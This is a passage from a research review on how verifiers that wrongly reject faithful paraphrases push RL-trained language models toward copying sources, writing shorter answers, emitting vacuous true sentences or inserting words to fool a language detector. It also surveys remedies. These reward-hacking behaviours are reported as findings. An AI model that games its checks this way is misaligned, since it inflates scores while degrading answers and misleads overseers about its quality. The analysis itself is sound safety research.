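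| β | Copying with original verifier | Copying with repaired verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 40% |
| 0.04 | 99% | 65% |

Pham and colleagues use a β of 0.04 in their main training runs, but the last row does not predict their results, because real training stops before it reaches the optimum and because their answers usually contain several sentences, each of which contributes only part of the reward. With four sentences per answer and a β of 0.1, the same calculation gives 38% and 28% if the policy chooses each sentence's style independently.

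The calculation also assumes that the policy can use only each style's success rate. If it could instead predict the verdict on every sentence, so that R is 1 or 0, it could keep the paraphrases that the verifier accepts. Copying would then rise only to about 31% with the original verifier and 26% with the repaired one. But the paraphrases that the verifier rejects, many of them true, would almost disappear, because their odds relative to accepted sentences would fall by a factor of about 22,000.

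A real policy probably falls in between, since it can learn some of the verifier's biases but can't predict every verdict. Pham and colleagues' figures show that even among authored sentences, their verifiers favor those closest to the source. A policy that learned this could drift toward the source's wording without its sentences counting as copied.

Raising β weakens the effect of the error, but it also weakens the useful effects of training. In the example, a true authored sentence earns 0.6 more than a false one. That difference multiplies the odds of the true sentence by about 400 at a β of 0.1, but by only 1.8 at a β of 1. Pham and colleagues likewise object that a larger penalty reduces the gain in reward along with the shortcut.

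Lowering β can also narrow the range of outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that as β shrinks, any advantage in acceptance eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. The model may then be unable to represent the ideal policy, and training tends to concentrate on a few accepted outputs, which are much easier to learn. Those outputs seem likely to be copied sentences.

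### Rewards for whole answers

Pham and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages every word of that answer.

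Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare rejections count heavily. If the verifier accepts seven one-sentence answers and rejects the eighth, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the rejected one gets −2.6. Training can therefore push a policy strongly away from a faithful paraphrase, even if the policy seldom makes mistakes.

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so the push toward copying is less direct than the reward formula might suggest. Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO would treat the sentences in their untrained models' answers, and found that accepted paraphrases would do about as well as copies. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would encourage 72% of the copied ones and 76% of the authored ones that the verifier accepted and that added information beyond the question.

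The reported counts imply that GRPO would encourage about 61% of all authored sentences, including vacuous ones, compared with 72% of copied ones. The difference comes mainly from rejected sentences, of which GRPO would encourage only 21%. It's unclear how many of the rejections were false negatives.

### A verifier that rejected English

The clearest experiment on systematic false negatives uses arithmetic, where the correct verdict is always known. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". They started with a correct verifier and added one kind of error at a time. Each model trained for up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem.

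In the most extreme test, the verifier rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a language-detection program classified it as being in a language other than English. At first the verifier rejected nearly all the correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the program misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a correct verifier.

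Egashira and colleagues also tried milder errors based on a formatting marker that opens a displayed equation. They tried errors in the opposite direction as well. The table gives the percentage of answers that were actually correct after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects right answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
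| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

In three of the four tests with the marker, the false negatives did almost no lasting harm. In the fourth, OLMo lost nine points when the verifier required the marker. OLMo also ended at about 80% when the verifier randomly rejected half the right answers, so a model whose learning is delayed doesn't always recover fully within the training budget. The false positives were much more harmful, because the models could earn full reward without solving the problem.

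False negatives only delay learning if the policy sometimes produces a right answer that the verifier accepts, because training can then make such answers more common. If 1% of a model's answers are both right and accepted, about 4% of groups of four will contain at least one, which is two or three of the 64 groups in each step. Learning stalls if the verifier accepts no form of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues give the example of a verifier that rejects every answer in a domain, which leaves the policy with no useful signal there.

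Errors that resemble those of real verifiers can do more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based verifier's natural false negatives led to a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers corrected them. In another of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the verifier rejected 5% of right answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in both. After training, the model averaged 17.6% on six mathematics tests, down from 20.3% before. The factor for random error is positive at all these rates, which implies that the model should have improved. But the verifier also accepted wrong answers, so false negatives alone may not explain the loss.

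### From arithmetic to source support

The lesson most likely to carry over is that a policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. Xin does not count a rejection as a bug if the program never claimed to support that kind of answer, but the policy loses the reward either way.

An arithmetic answer in Chinese is as correct as one in English, so Egashira and colleagues could treat the change of language as an indirect route to better arithmetic. A policy that avoids the verifier's error by copying the source, however, loses the ability to restate it in its own words, which may be part of what the developer wanted. A test that counted only supported sentences would not detect this loss and might show an improvement.

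Copying is also easier for a model to discover during training than answering in Chinese. The starting models in Pham and colleagues' study already copied a good deal, so the verifier had many copied sentences to reward from the first step. Copying may therefore start to increase with little or no delay from which the developer could tell that something is wrong.

The verifier's error rate may not reveal the problem either, because it can fall as the policy copies more, even if the verifier hasn't improved. In the invented example, the original verifier wrongly rejects about 15% of all supported sentences when the policy copies 25% of the time, but only about 5% when the policy copies 79% of the time, because the policy then writes fewer of the sentences that the verifier misjudges. Researchers can track this change in arithmetic because they know every correct answer, but in support checking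 they would need people to label new samples during training.

A reward can penalize paraphrase even without a verifier. Some methods reward the policy according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer, and Gupta and Joshi report that these rewards also give correct paraphrases too little credit.

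## What models learn when trained against such a verifier

Researchers have measured how a model's wording changes when they train it to satisfy a source-support verifier. In an early study of news summaries, the model moved only slightly toward the source's wording. In a 2026 study of longer answers, one model ended up writing much less and copying most of it from the source. Neither study directly measured how much of the change came from false negatives, but the published figures narrow the possible range.

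### An early run on news summaries

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used the NLI model from *TRUE* as a reward. Their policy was T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset. They rewarded it for summaries that the verifier gave a high probability of entailment, and penalized it for drifting from the starting model.

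The policy had a lot to fix on XSum. The dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the source, so many summaries contain facts that the source lacks. Earlier researchers had found that only about 20% of the summaries were entailed by their sources. A model that imitates these summaries learns to add facts that aren't in the source.

The table compares the starting model with two trained versions. The last two rows multiply average length by average coverage, so they are approximate.

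| | Before training | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the verifier accepts (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Summaries people judge supported (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words also in the article | 15.0 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| Words not in the article | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

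With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries the verifier accepted rose by 31 points and the share human raters judged supported rose by 29, so the gain was largely real. The raters also found these summaries more concise and better focused on the important points.

Coverage rose because the policy dropped about a third of its own words while using only slightly fewer of the article's. There was little verbatim copying. If every match were a single word, a coverage of 75% would give a density of 0.75, so a density of 0.98 leaves room for only a few longer runs.

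To see how the policy learned to pass the verifier, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the run with the stronger penalty. The verdict on each had changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had left out a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. The rest mostly involved a different claim or a different person or thing. The policy could make all of these changes without copying the article's wording.

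False negatives may have contributed to the shift toward the article's wording, because a verifier that wrongly rejects a reworded detail also rewards the policy for omitting it. The study doesn't report how many of the earlier rejections were wrong. But the total shift was small, and removing invented details would also move the summaries toward the article's wording. By the end, the verifier's main fault was that it was too lenient. A majority of raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the most faithful version. Of those 39, 28 contained a small invention, such as a name or a job title, and the verifier had accepted most of these.

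On a second dataset, of Reddit posts and their summaries, the verifier already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries, so there was much less to fix. Training raised this to 99.4%, while coverage rose from 91.4% to 92.9% and density from 3.86 to 4.14. Correcting real errors is a less obvious explanation for the increases in coverage and density here, but they are very small, and the raters judged only the BBC summaries.

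Model size also mattered. A T5 model with 220 million parameters, trained with the stronger penalty, learned to write summaries about half as long as the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models are less prone to this kind of shortcut. But the models in the next study were far more capable and took more extreme shortcuts.

### Longer answers without a penalty

Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the faithfulness reward with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the verifier. Their main training method was GRPO, which favors answers that score above the average for the same question. The GRPO runs described here had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

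The prompt included the instruction to answer "in your own words", so copying violated it. The table shows results on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that each have several short correct answers. Exact match is the share of those short answers that appear in the model's response. All columns except length are percentages.

| Model and training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Answers with no authored sentence | Exact match |
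|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 15.4 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 81.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 87.3 | 45.5 | 24.0 | 47.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 99.8 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

Under GRPO, Qwen's reward rose almost to the maximum, but its answers got worse. They became much shorter within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the midpoint. By the end, a typical answer was about one sentence long, and four in five answers contained nothing that counted as the model's own writing.

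As with the news summaries, Qwen didn't copy more text in total after training. Multiplying answer length by copy share gives about 29 copied words per answer before training and 10 afterwards. Its own words fell further, from about 45 per answer to fewer than four, so the answers were much shorter and came largely from the passages.

Answers shrink because the reward is the share of sentences the verifier accepts. If it accepts two sentences out of three, deleting the third raises the score from 0.67 to 1. Even a perfect verifier would reward deleting an unsupported sentence, but a verifier with false negatives also rewards deleting supported sentences that it wrongly rejects.

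After training, Llama's most frequent sentences were instead "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which the question alone supports. These sentences earned nearly full reward while answering almost nothing, and the copy share fell to 4.6%. Because they are true, a perfect verifier would accept them too, so fixing the false negatives would not have removed this shortcut.

Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers sampled from the untrained model. In each pair, they marked the answer with the higher faithfulness reward as better. The changes went in the same direction as under GRPO but were much smaller. Copied text stayed at about 30 words per answer, while the model's own words fell from 45 to 26. One likely reason the changes were smaller is that DPO used only answers the untrained model had written. Under GRPO, the model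 writes new answers throughout training, so once it starts to use a shortcut, it can earn more reward by using it more.

The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why there was so little copying in the first. Roit and colleagues penalized drift, and their verifier scored a single sentence, so the policy couldn't raise its score by deleting other sentences. Their starting model also made many real mistakes, and correcting those was enough to increase its reward a lot.

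### How much of the copying false negatives explain

Copying alone cannot explain Qwen's final reward. Before training, the verifier rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen wrote itself on ASQA and 4.2% of those it copied. If Qwen had copied every sentence and nothing else had changed, its reward would have been 95.8. It reached 98.9, so Qwen must also have learned which sentences the verifier was least likely to reject.

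The 11.1-point difference between the two rejection rates gave copying an advantage at the start. Part of the difference comes from false negatives and part from real errors, and separating them requires human labels. The closest substitute is a second model, Gemma-4-31B, which Pham and colleagues used to judge authored sentences and kept out of training.

Gemma labeled only 5.1% of Qwen's authored sentences on ASQA unsupported, while the verifier rejected 15.3%. If Gemma's labels are correct, at most 5.1 points of those rejections were correct and at least 10.2 were false negatives. The verifier rejected 4.2% of copied sentences, so false negatives on those cannot exceed 4.2 points. False negatives therefore account for at least 10.2 − 4.2 = 6.0 points of the 11.1-point gap in rejection rates between authored and copied sentences. The table repeats this calculation for the two models and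 the two question collections used in training.

| Model and collection | Verifier rejects, authored (%) | Verifier rejects, copied (%) | Gemma rejects, authored (%) | Least part of the gap due to false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ASQA | 15.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 of 11.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, RAGTruth | 7.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 of 4.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 18.3 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 0.8 of 12.5 points |
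| Llama-3.1-8B, RAGTruth | 9.1 | 4.6 | 8.5 | None |

By these figures, false negatives explain about half or more of copying's initial advantage for Qwen, and possibly very little of it for Llama. This is consistent with Qwen being the model that learned to copy, but with one run of each model, the match could easily be a coincidence.

The estimate for Qwen depends heavily on the threshold below which Gemma's probability of support counts as an error. Gemma gave 46% of sentences a probability below 0.001, but the threshold was 0.00000000035. Pham and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human labels on half of RAGTruth's responses. On the other half, Gemma reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 with this threshold, compared with 0.75 for the reward's verifier. This is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but RAGTruth's responses came from older models. A higher threshold would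 find more errors in Qwen's sentences and could reduce the minimum to zero. Gemma and the reward's verifier also judged different samples of each policy's writing.

The study has human labels for one of the untrained models, Llama-3.1-8B. Annotators read 250 sentences that the model had written itself in answer to ELI5 questions, and found 33.2% unsupported. The verifier rejects 24.3% of the model's authored sentences on ELI5, so here it seems to wrongly accept more sentences than it wrongly rejects. It may still reject many supported sentences, since the two rates don't show whether the annotators and the verifier rejected the same ones.

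These calculations apply only to the start of training. By the end, Qwen wrote so few sentences of its own that the verifier had few to misjudge.

### The experiment that would separate the causes

Each study trained its policies against a single verifier, so we can't compare how much they copy under different verifiers. The missing experiment would train the same model on the same questions with two verifiers that differ only in how many faithful paraphrases they accept.

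The easiest way to get such a pair is to copy the best available verifier and make the copy also reject, say, 15% of the authored sentences that the original accepts, leaving its other verdicts unchanged. Few of these sentences would be unsupported ones that the original had wrongly accepted. If 90% of authored sentences are supported, and the original accepts 95% of the supported ones and 20% of the others, about 98% of the extra rejections will be of supported sentences.

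A third verifier should initially reject as many of the accepted sentences as the damaged one does, but at random. If 40% of the accepted sentences are copied, the damaged verifier rejects 15% of the other 60%, or 9% of the total, so the third would reject a random 9%. Without this control, a difference between the results from the first two could mean only that a stricter verifier makes a policy more cautious.

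Suppose, using invented numbers, that the copy share starts at 39% and rises to 50% with the original verifier, 51% with the random one and 65% with the damaged one. Training with the original verifier would then have added 11 points of copying, and the additional false negatives would have added another 15. Repeating the experiment with the fault at 5% and 30% instead of 15% would show whether copying grows with the fault. People would also need to label authored sentences before and after training, because a policy might copy more while its authored sentences become more accurate.

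The experiment would not need much compute. Pham and colleagues report that one run of a 9-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. At that rate, three runs with each of the three verifiers would take less than a day and a half. Repeated runs matter because the plain GRPO results above come from one run per model.

The closest existing experiment is the arithmetic one by Egashira and colleagues, in which the verifier rejected English. It shows that false negatives alone can change how a policy writes. But the verifier accepted almost none of those models' answers at the start of training, whereas a policy that works from documents can already earn most of the reward.

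### Research agents trained to cite

Similar rewards are used to train research agents, which run their own searches and write cited reports. Their developers know copying is a risk, but there are few published figures on how much the trained agents copy.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent mainly on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model writes for each question. During training, that model compares the agent's answers and adds new criteria, including negative ones for bad habits. The paper's example of a habit that negative criteria can suppress is copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. The paper doesn't report how often the agent did this.

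The citation reward is also more lenient than the faithfulness reward. A judge rates each claim as fully, partially or not supported by the cited text, and a separate check determines whether that text is relevant. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a claim with relevant citations scores 1 for full support, 0.67 for partial support and 0 for none. These scores make up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends only on whether the citations point to text the agent retrieved.

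In a report with ten claims, wrongly rating one paraphrase as partially supported lowers the citation reward by 0.02. Wrongly rejecting it lowers the citation reward by 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the faithfulness reward. The citation reward was also one of several and applied only for the first 650 steps. When Shao and colleagues continued a run both with and without it, the agents performed about equally well. This suggests that the reward had little effect on quality in either direction, though it doesn't show whether the reward changed the wording.

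They also tried Qwen3-8B as the judge in place of GPT-4.1-mini, and the agent's average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. This is close to the missing experiment, but they also changed the model that writes the rubrics, and the comparison measured the quality of the agent's output rather than how much it copied.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines its citation scores with the same 60% and 40% weights. It prints the judge's instructions, which describe a statement as fully supported when it and the source text are "almost identical". A judge model could take this to mean identical in meaning. If it took the phrase literally, it would be following its instructions when it denied full marks to a faithful paraphrase, and a better model would follow them more closely.

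A reward can also avoid the issue by checking the cited documents instead of sentences. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the judge checks whether the cited documents together contain every step needed to reach the final answer, so copying a document's wording doesn't raise the agent's score. The agent could raise it by citing every document it retrieved, so a second score penalizes irrelevant citations.

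In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) wanted a reward that checked whether a search agent's final answer followed from its last piece of reasoning. They first tried an NLI model similar to the one Roit and colleagues used. It often rejected answers that clearly did follow, perhaps because it had been trained on pairs of full sentences and the answers were only a few words long. For one agent, it accepted 46% of answers to questions that need several searches.

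Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a test of whether the answer appears word for word in the reasoning, which accepted 77% for the same agent. The new test requires copying, so it can also reject legitimate paraphrases, as they acknowledge. This probably does little harm with short answers such as names and dates, and the test's weight is only 0.02, against 1 for getting the answer right. The same rule applied to whole sentences would forbid paraphrase altogether.

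Another of their rewards, for reasoning that makes proper use of the search results, shows that timing can matter. When they applied it from the first step, the agent's faithfulness score rose to 0.766, but the agent answered 43.3% of questions correctly. When they delayed it until after the first pass through the training data, the faithfulness score was 0.697, but accuracy was 44.7%. They regard the first result as a form of reward hacking. It can't be counted as evidence of copying, because it is unclear how the agent raised its faithfulness score.

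### Whether copying is a fault

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) want models to copy from their sources. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, they argue that a model that quotes its source has fewer chances to distort it, and that the quotation itself is evidence that the answer is faithful. They are particularly concerned with medicine, where a patient asking about a rare disease may be unable to tell whether a paraphrase is accurate.

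Their first piece of evidence is that, among six models answering the same 839 questions, those that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. The models can differ in many ways besides copying, but sentence-level human labels on the same dataset show the same association, as the section on human-labelled claims described.

They then used DPO with only 365 examples to train models to prefer answers that copy heavily. The main test was FaithEval, where the passages contradict what a model is likely to have learned and the correct answer is the one in the passage. Their version of Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method, which used 18,000 examples.

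Copying may not account for all of that large improvement. When the correct answer to a training question was known, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best copying response and added wrong answers to the other copying responses. So the model was learning to give the passage's answer as well as to copy. They had also filtered the training examples with MiniCheck and AlignScore, so any preference those verifiers have for copied text could have influenced which examples remained.

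In their tests, one prompt had the model copy sentences from the source and write short transitions between them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two verifiers gave these answers an average score of 82, compared with 71 for a conventional prompt. But a language model that compared answers for twisted facts and false causal links rated the copied answers much lower, at 1387 against 1536 on a chess-style scale. Two of the other three models showed the same reversal. The judge could be mistaken, but a transition such as "as a result" can easily turn two true sentences into a false claim, and a verifier that checks each sentence separately might miss it.

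When the prompt allowed only copying and reordering, the judge rated the answers above the conventional ones for all four models. This rating is better evidence for quotation because it doesn't depend on the verifiers. However, the answers can read awkwardly because they have no transitions.

Some questions can only be answered by synthesis. One ELI5 question in Pham and colleagues' study is about what Linux is, what it does and why it is so popular. The five retrieved passages include a list of interview questions, part of a manual's contents and a paragraph about web hosting. No sentence in them answers the whole question, so the writer has to combine information. Readers may also value synthesis. The same study cites *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, for the finding that more precise citations went along with more copying and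 lower perceived usefulness. This is a correlation, and the systems of 2023 produced much weaker writing than today's.

Qwen seems to have lost most of the information under GRPO because its answers became much shorter, so its collapse is not an argument against quotation. Its answers lost four fifths of their length, and exact match fell by 18 points. Under DPO the copy share also rose, by about 15 points, but answers lost only a quarter of their length and exact match fell by less than four points. A model that quoted at length might have kept most of the information that Qwen lost.

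Copying a source's words can still misrepresent it. If a source says "Critics deny that the firm sacked half of its employees", a model can copy the last seven words exactly and reverse the meaning. Even a complete sentence can mislead if its meaning depends on the one before it.

Whether a model should quote or paraphrase depends on the use. A lawyer checking the terms of a contract probably wants the exact words, while someone asking for a simple explanation does not. But a developer who wants quotations doesn't need a verifier to reward them, because a program can check a quotation by searching the source for it. Verifiers are needed mainly for reworded sentences, which a text search can't check, but those are the sentences they are most likely to reject wrongly.

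## Remedies that have been tried

A good remedy would make a verifier accept more faithful paraphrases but no more false claims. Some researchers have tried to improve the verifier's verdicts, while others have kept the verifier and changed the reward. None of the studies below reports how often a verifier accepts true and false low-overlap claims before and after the remedy, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

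### Training the verifier on paraphrases

The most obvious remedy is to include reworded claims in the verifier's training data. Mujahid and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, tested a similar method, CPIL, which rewords both a document and a claim by translating them into another language and back. CPIL assumes that this doesn't change the label.

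Training then has two stages. In the first, the model learns to represent different wordings of the same document and claim similarly, and to represent supported and unsupported claims about the same document differently, which it can't do by topic alone. In the second, it learns to label claims as supported or unsupported. CPIL leaves out any pair of supported and unsupported claims that the model represents almost as similarly as two wordings of one claim, because a wrong label or a bad translation might explain the similarity.

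CPIL used 2–3% of a larger pool of labelled examples and scored 81.0 to 81.6 macro-F1 on LLM-AggreFact, higher than any other small verifier in the comparison. Macro-F1 averages the scores for supported and unsupported claims, so the result suggests that CPIL didn't simply become more lenient. But it doesn't show whether the verifier accepts more paraphrases.

CPIL may not teach a verifier to accept paraphrase, because it translates the document and the claim together. If "sacked" becomes "dismissed" in both, the wording is new, but the claim still shares that word with the document. The model may learn that the choice of words doesn't matter without learning that a claim and its document can use different words. Pairing the original document with the translated claim would teach this more directly.

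A training set designed for this problem would also need false claims worded very differently from the source. If every low-overlap example were supported, the model could learn to accept any claim with low overlap. Developers would also have to test the trained model on low-overlap examples, since the debiasing methods that Rajaee and colleagues tried improved results at high overlap but left low-overlap rejections about as common as before.

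### Moving the threshold

Lowering a verifier's threshold makes it accept more claims of every kind. Godbole and Jia tested whether a better threshold could make Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates of error rates more accurate. Using RAGTruth, which has labelled responses from six language models, they chose a threshold on one model's responses, applied it to the other five, and repeated this for each model. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates.

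| RAGTruth subset | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM news summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Text from business data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the threshold to match the error rate improved the estimates on all four subsets, while tuning it for balanced accuracy made them worse on all four. Tuning for balanced accuracy can have this effect when most claims are supported. Suppose 95% are, and one threshold accepts 80% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but because it rejects one supported claim in five, it labels 23% of all claims unsupported when only 5% are. Another threshold that accepts 96% of supported claims and rejects 50% of unsupported ones has a balanced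 accuracy of only 73%, but it labels about 6% of all claims unsupported.

Matching the average error rate doesn't make the verifier fair to paraphrases, though. The invented figures below are for 500 copied sentences, 490 of them supported, and 500 authored sentences, 450 of them supported.

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Supported authored sentences rejected | 90 of 450 (20%) | 31 of 450 (7%) |
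| Supported copied sentences rejected | 5 of 490 (1%) | 1 of 490 (0.2%) |
| Unsupported sentences accepted | 15 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| All sentences rejected | 140 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |

With the lower threshold, the verifier rejects exactly 6% of the sentences, which matches the true error rate because its 32 wrong rejections and 32 wrong acceptances cancel out. Thirty-one of the wrong rejections are of authored sentences, so copying is still safer for the policy. The verifier now accepts many more true paraphrases, but it also accepts more than twice as many false sentences as before.

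A developer could instead lower the threshold only for claims that have little overlap with the source. This would work well if the verifier gives both true and false paraphrases low scores but still ranks the true ones higher. If its scores don't separate the two, no threshold will help. A threshold chosen before training may also stop working as the policy's style changes.

Some judges return only a label, so there is no threshold to adjust. For these, Godbole and Jia tried estimating the true error rate from the verifier's known rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. The results were inconsistent, and worst when they measured those rates on the most accurate model's responses, which contain few unsupported claims. This method changes only the overall estimate, so a rejected paraphrase would stay rejected.

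### Giving rejected answers a second reading

Another approach is to have a second verifier check whatever the first one rejects. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based program had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. Two language models had to agree before an answer counted as correct, and when the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, only one was wrong. The program most often rejected correct answers because it handled ordinary language badly, either in the answer or in the reference solution.

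TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer as input and classifies the rejection as correct or mistaken. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without this second check. The check raised the final score from 58.6% to 68.7% on a benchmark of problems whose answers are hard to verify, and added only 6% overhead to training.

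The same model gained about one point on two of the three ordinary benchmarks and lost about one point on the third. These results may understate the benefit, because Xu and colleagues graded these benchmarks with the same rule-based program that produces the false negatives. They used language models to grade the hard-to-verify benchmark.

Cai and colleagues also used TinyV to recheck a rule-based program's rejections, with less success. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the scores when a correction is added to the training update.

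| Model | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered the average for three of the four models, possibly because of the choice of training questions. Xu and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which the program had made false negatives. Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR, a collection whose answers Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify, so appeals probably had fewer mistakes to correct.

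A second verifier also makes mistakes, so how much it helps depends on how many of the first verifier's rejections were wrong. Suppose it accepts 90% of the right answers it rereads and 5% of the wrong ones. If 38.5% of 1,000 rejected answers are right, it recovers about 350 right answers and accepts about 30 wrong ones. If only 5% are right, it recovers 45 and accepts 48 wrong ones.

By this measure, source-support checks could be well suited to appeals, at least with some policies. If Gemma-4-31B's labels are correct, at least two thirds of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rejections of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences on ASQA were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B's sentences, the minimum is only about a third.

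But a second support verifier would have a harder task than TinyV, which has a reference answer to compare with and usually handles short answers. It would have to check the claim against the source, and it might share the first verifier's bias toward familiar wording. Some evidence suggests that verifiers differ enough for a second check to be useful. Godbole and Jia found that on five of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one of GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were rejected by both. This doesn't show which verifier was right when they disagreed.

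False acceptances are also a bigger concern, because support verifiers already accept many false claims and a second reading of the rejected ones can only add more. Suppose the first verifier accepts 80% of true paraphrases and 20% of false ones, and the second rereads those the first rejected, accepting 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Together they accept 92% of the true paraphrases and 36% of the false ones. A developer might still want the second reading, because most of a good policy's paraphrases are true. With 450 true paraphrases and 50 false ones, it recovers 54 true paraphrases and accepts eight more false ones.

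### Correcting the update for the error rate

Cai and colleagues' correction uses appeals to estimate b, the share of right answers that the program rejects. Each accepted answer then gets a weight of b in the training update, and each rejected answer gets b − 1. If b is 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and training neither favors nor penalizes right answers on average. Wrong answers have a negative average weight, so training makes them less common.

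A single estimate of b wouldn't remove a bias against paraphrase. Suppose the verifier rejects 1% of true copies and 20% of true paraphrases, and there are equal numbers of each. Then b is 0.105, and the average weight is 0.095 for true copies and −0.095 for true paraphrases. The difference of 0.19 is the same as the difference in acceptance rates before the correction. Separate estimates of 0.01 and 0.20 would make both averages zero. Nobody seems to have tried separate estimates for source support, and they would require an accurate false-negative rate for each level of overlap. The policy could still learn which particular paraphrases the verifier rejects.

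Cai and colleagues tested their correction on errors that depend on format. Training without the correction had lowered the model's average score to 17.6%, while training with it in the same experiment raised the score to 31.9%. This is encouraging, but a model could reach that score by moving to the safer formats. For source support, the equivalent would be a policy that becomes more accurate but also copies more.

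### Penalties on drift and copying

Pham and colleagues left the verifier unchanged and tried to discourage copying. The next table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. All columns except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
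| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO with copy-matched pairs | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

The KL penalty held Qwen's copy share steady, whereas plain GRPO had nearly doubled it. But refusals more than doubled and answers got shorter. The penalty was also less effective at preventing copying in the Llama models. Averaged over five question collections, Llama-3.2-3B's copy share rose from 40.3% to 49.4%.

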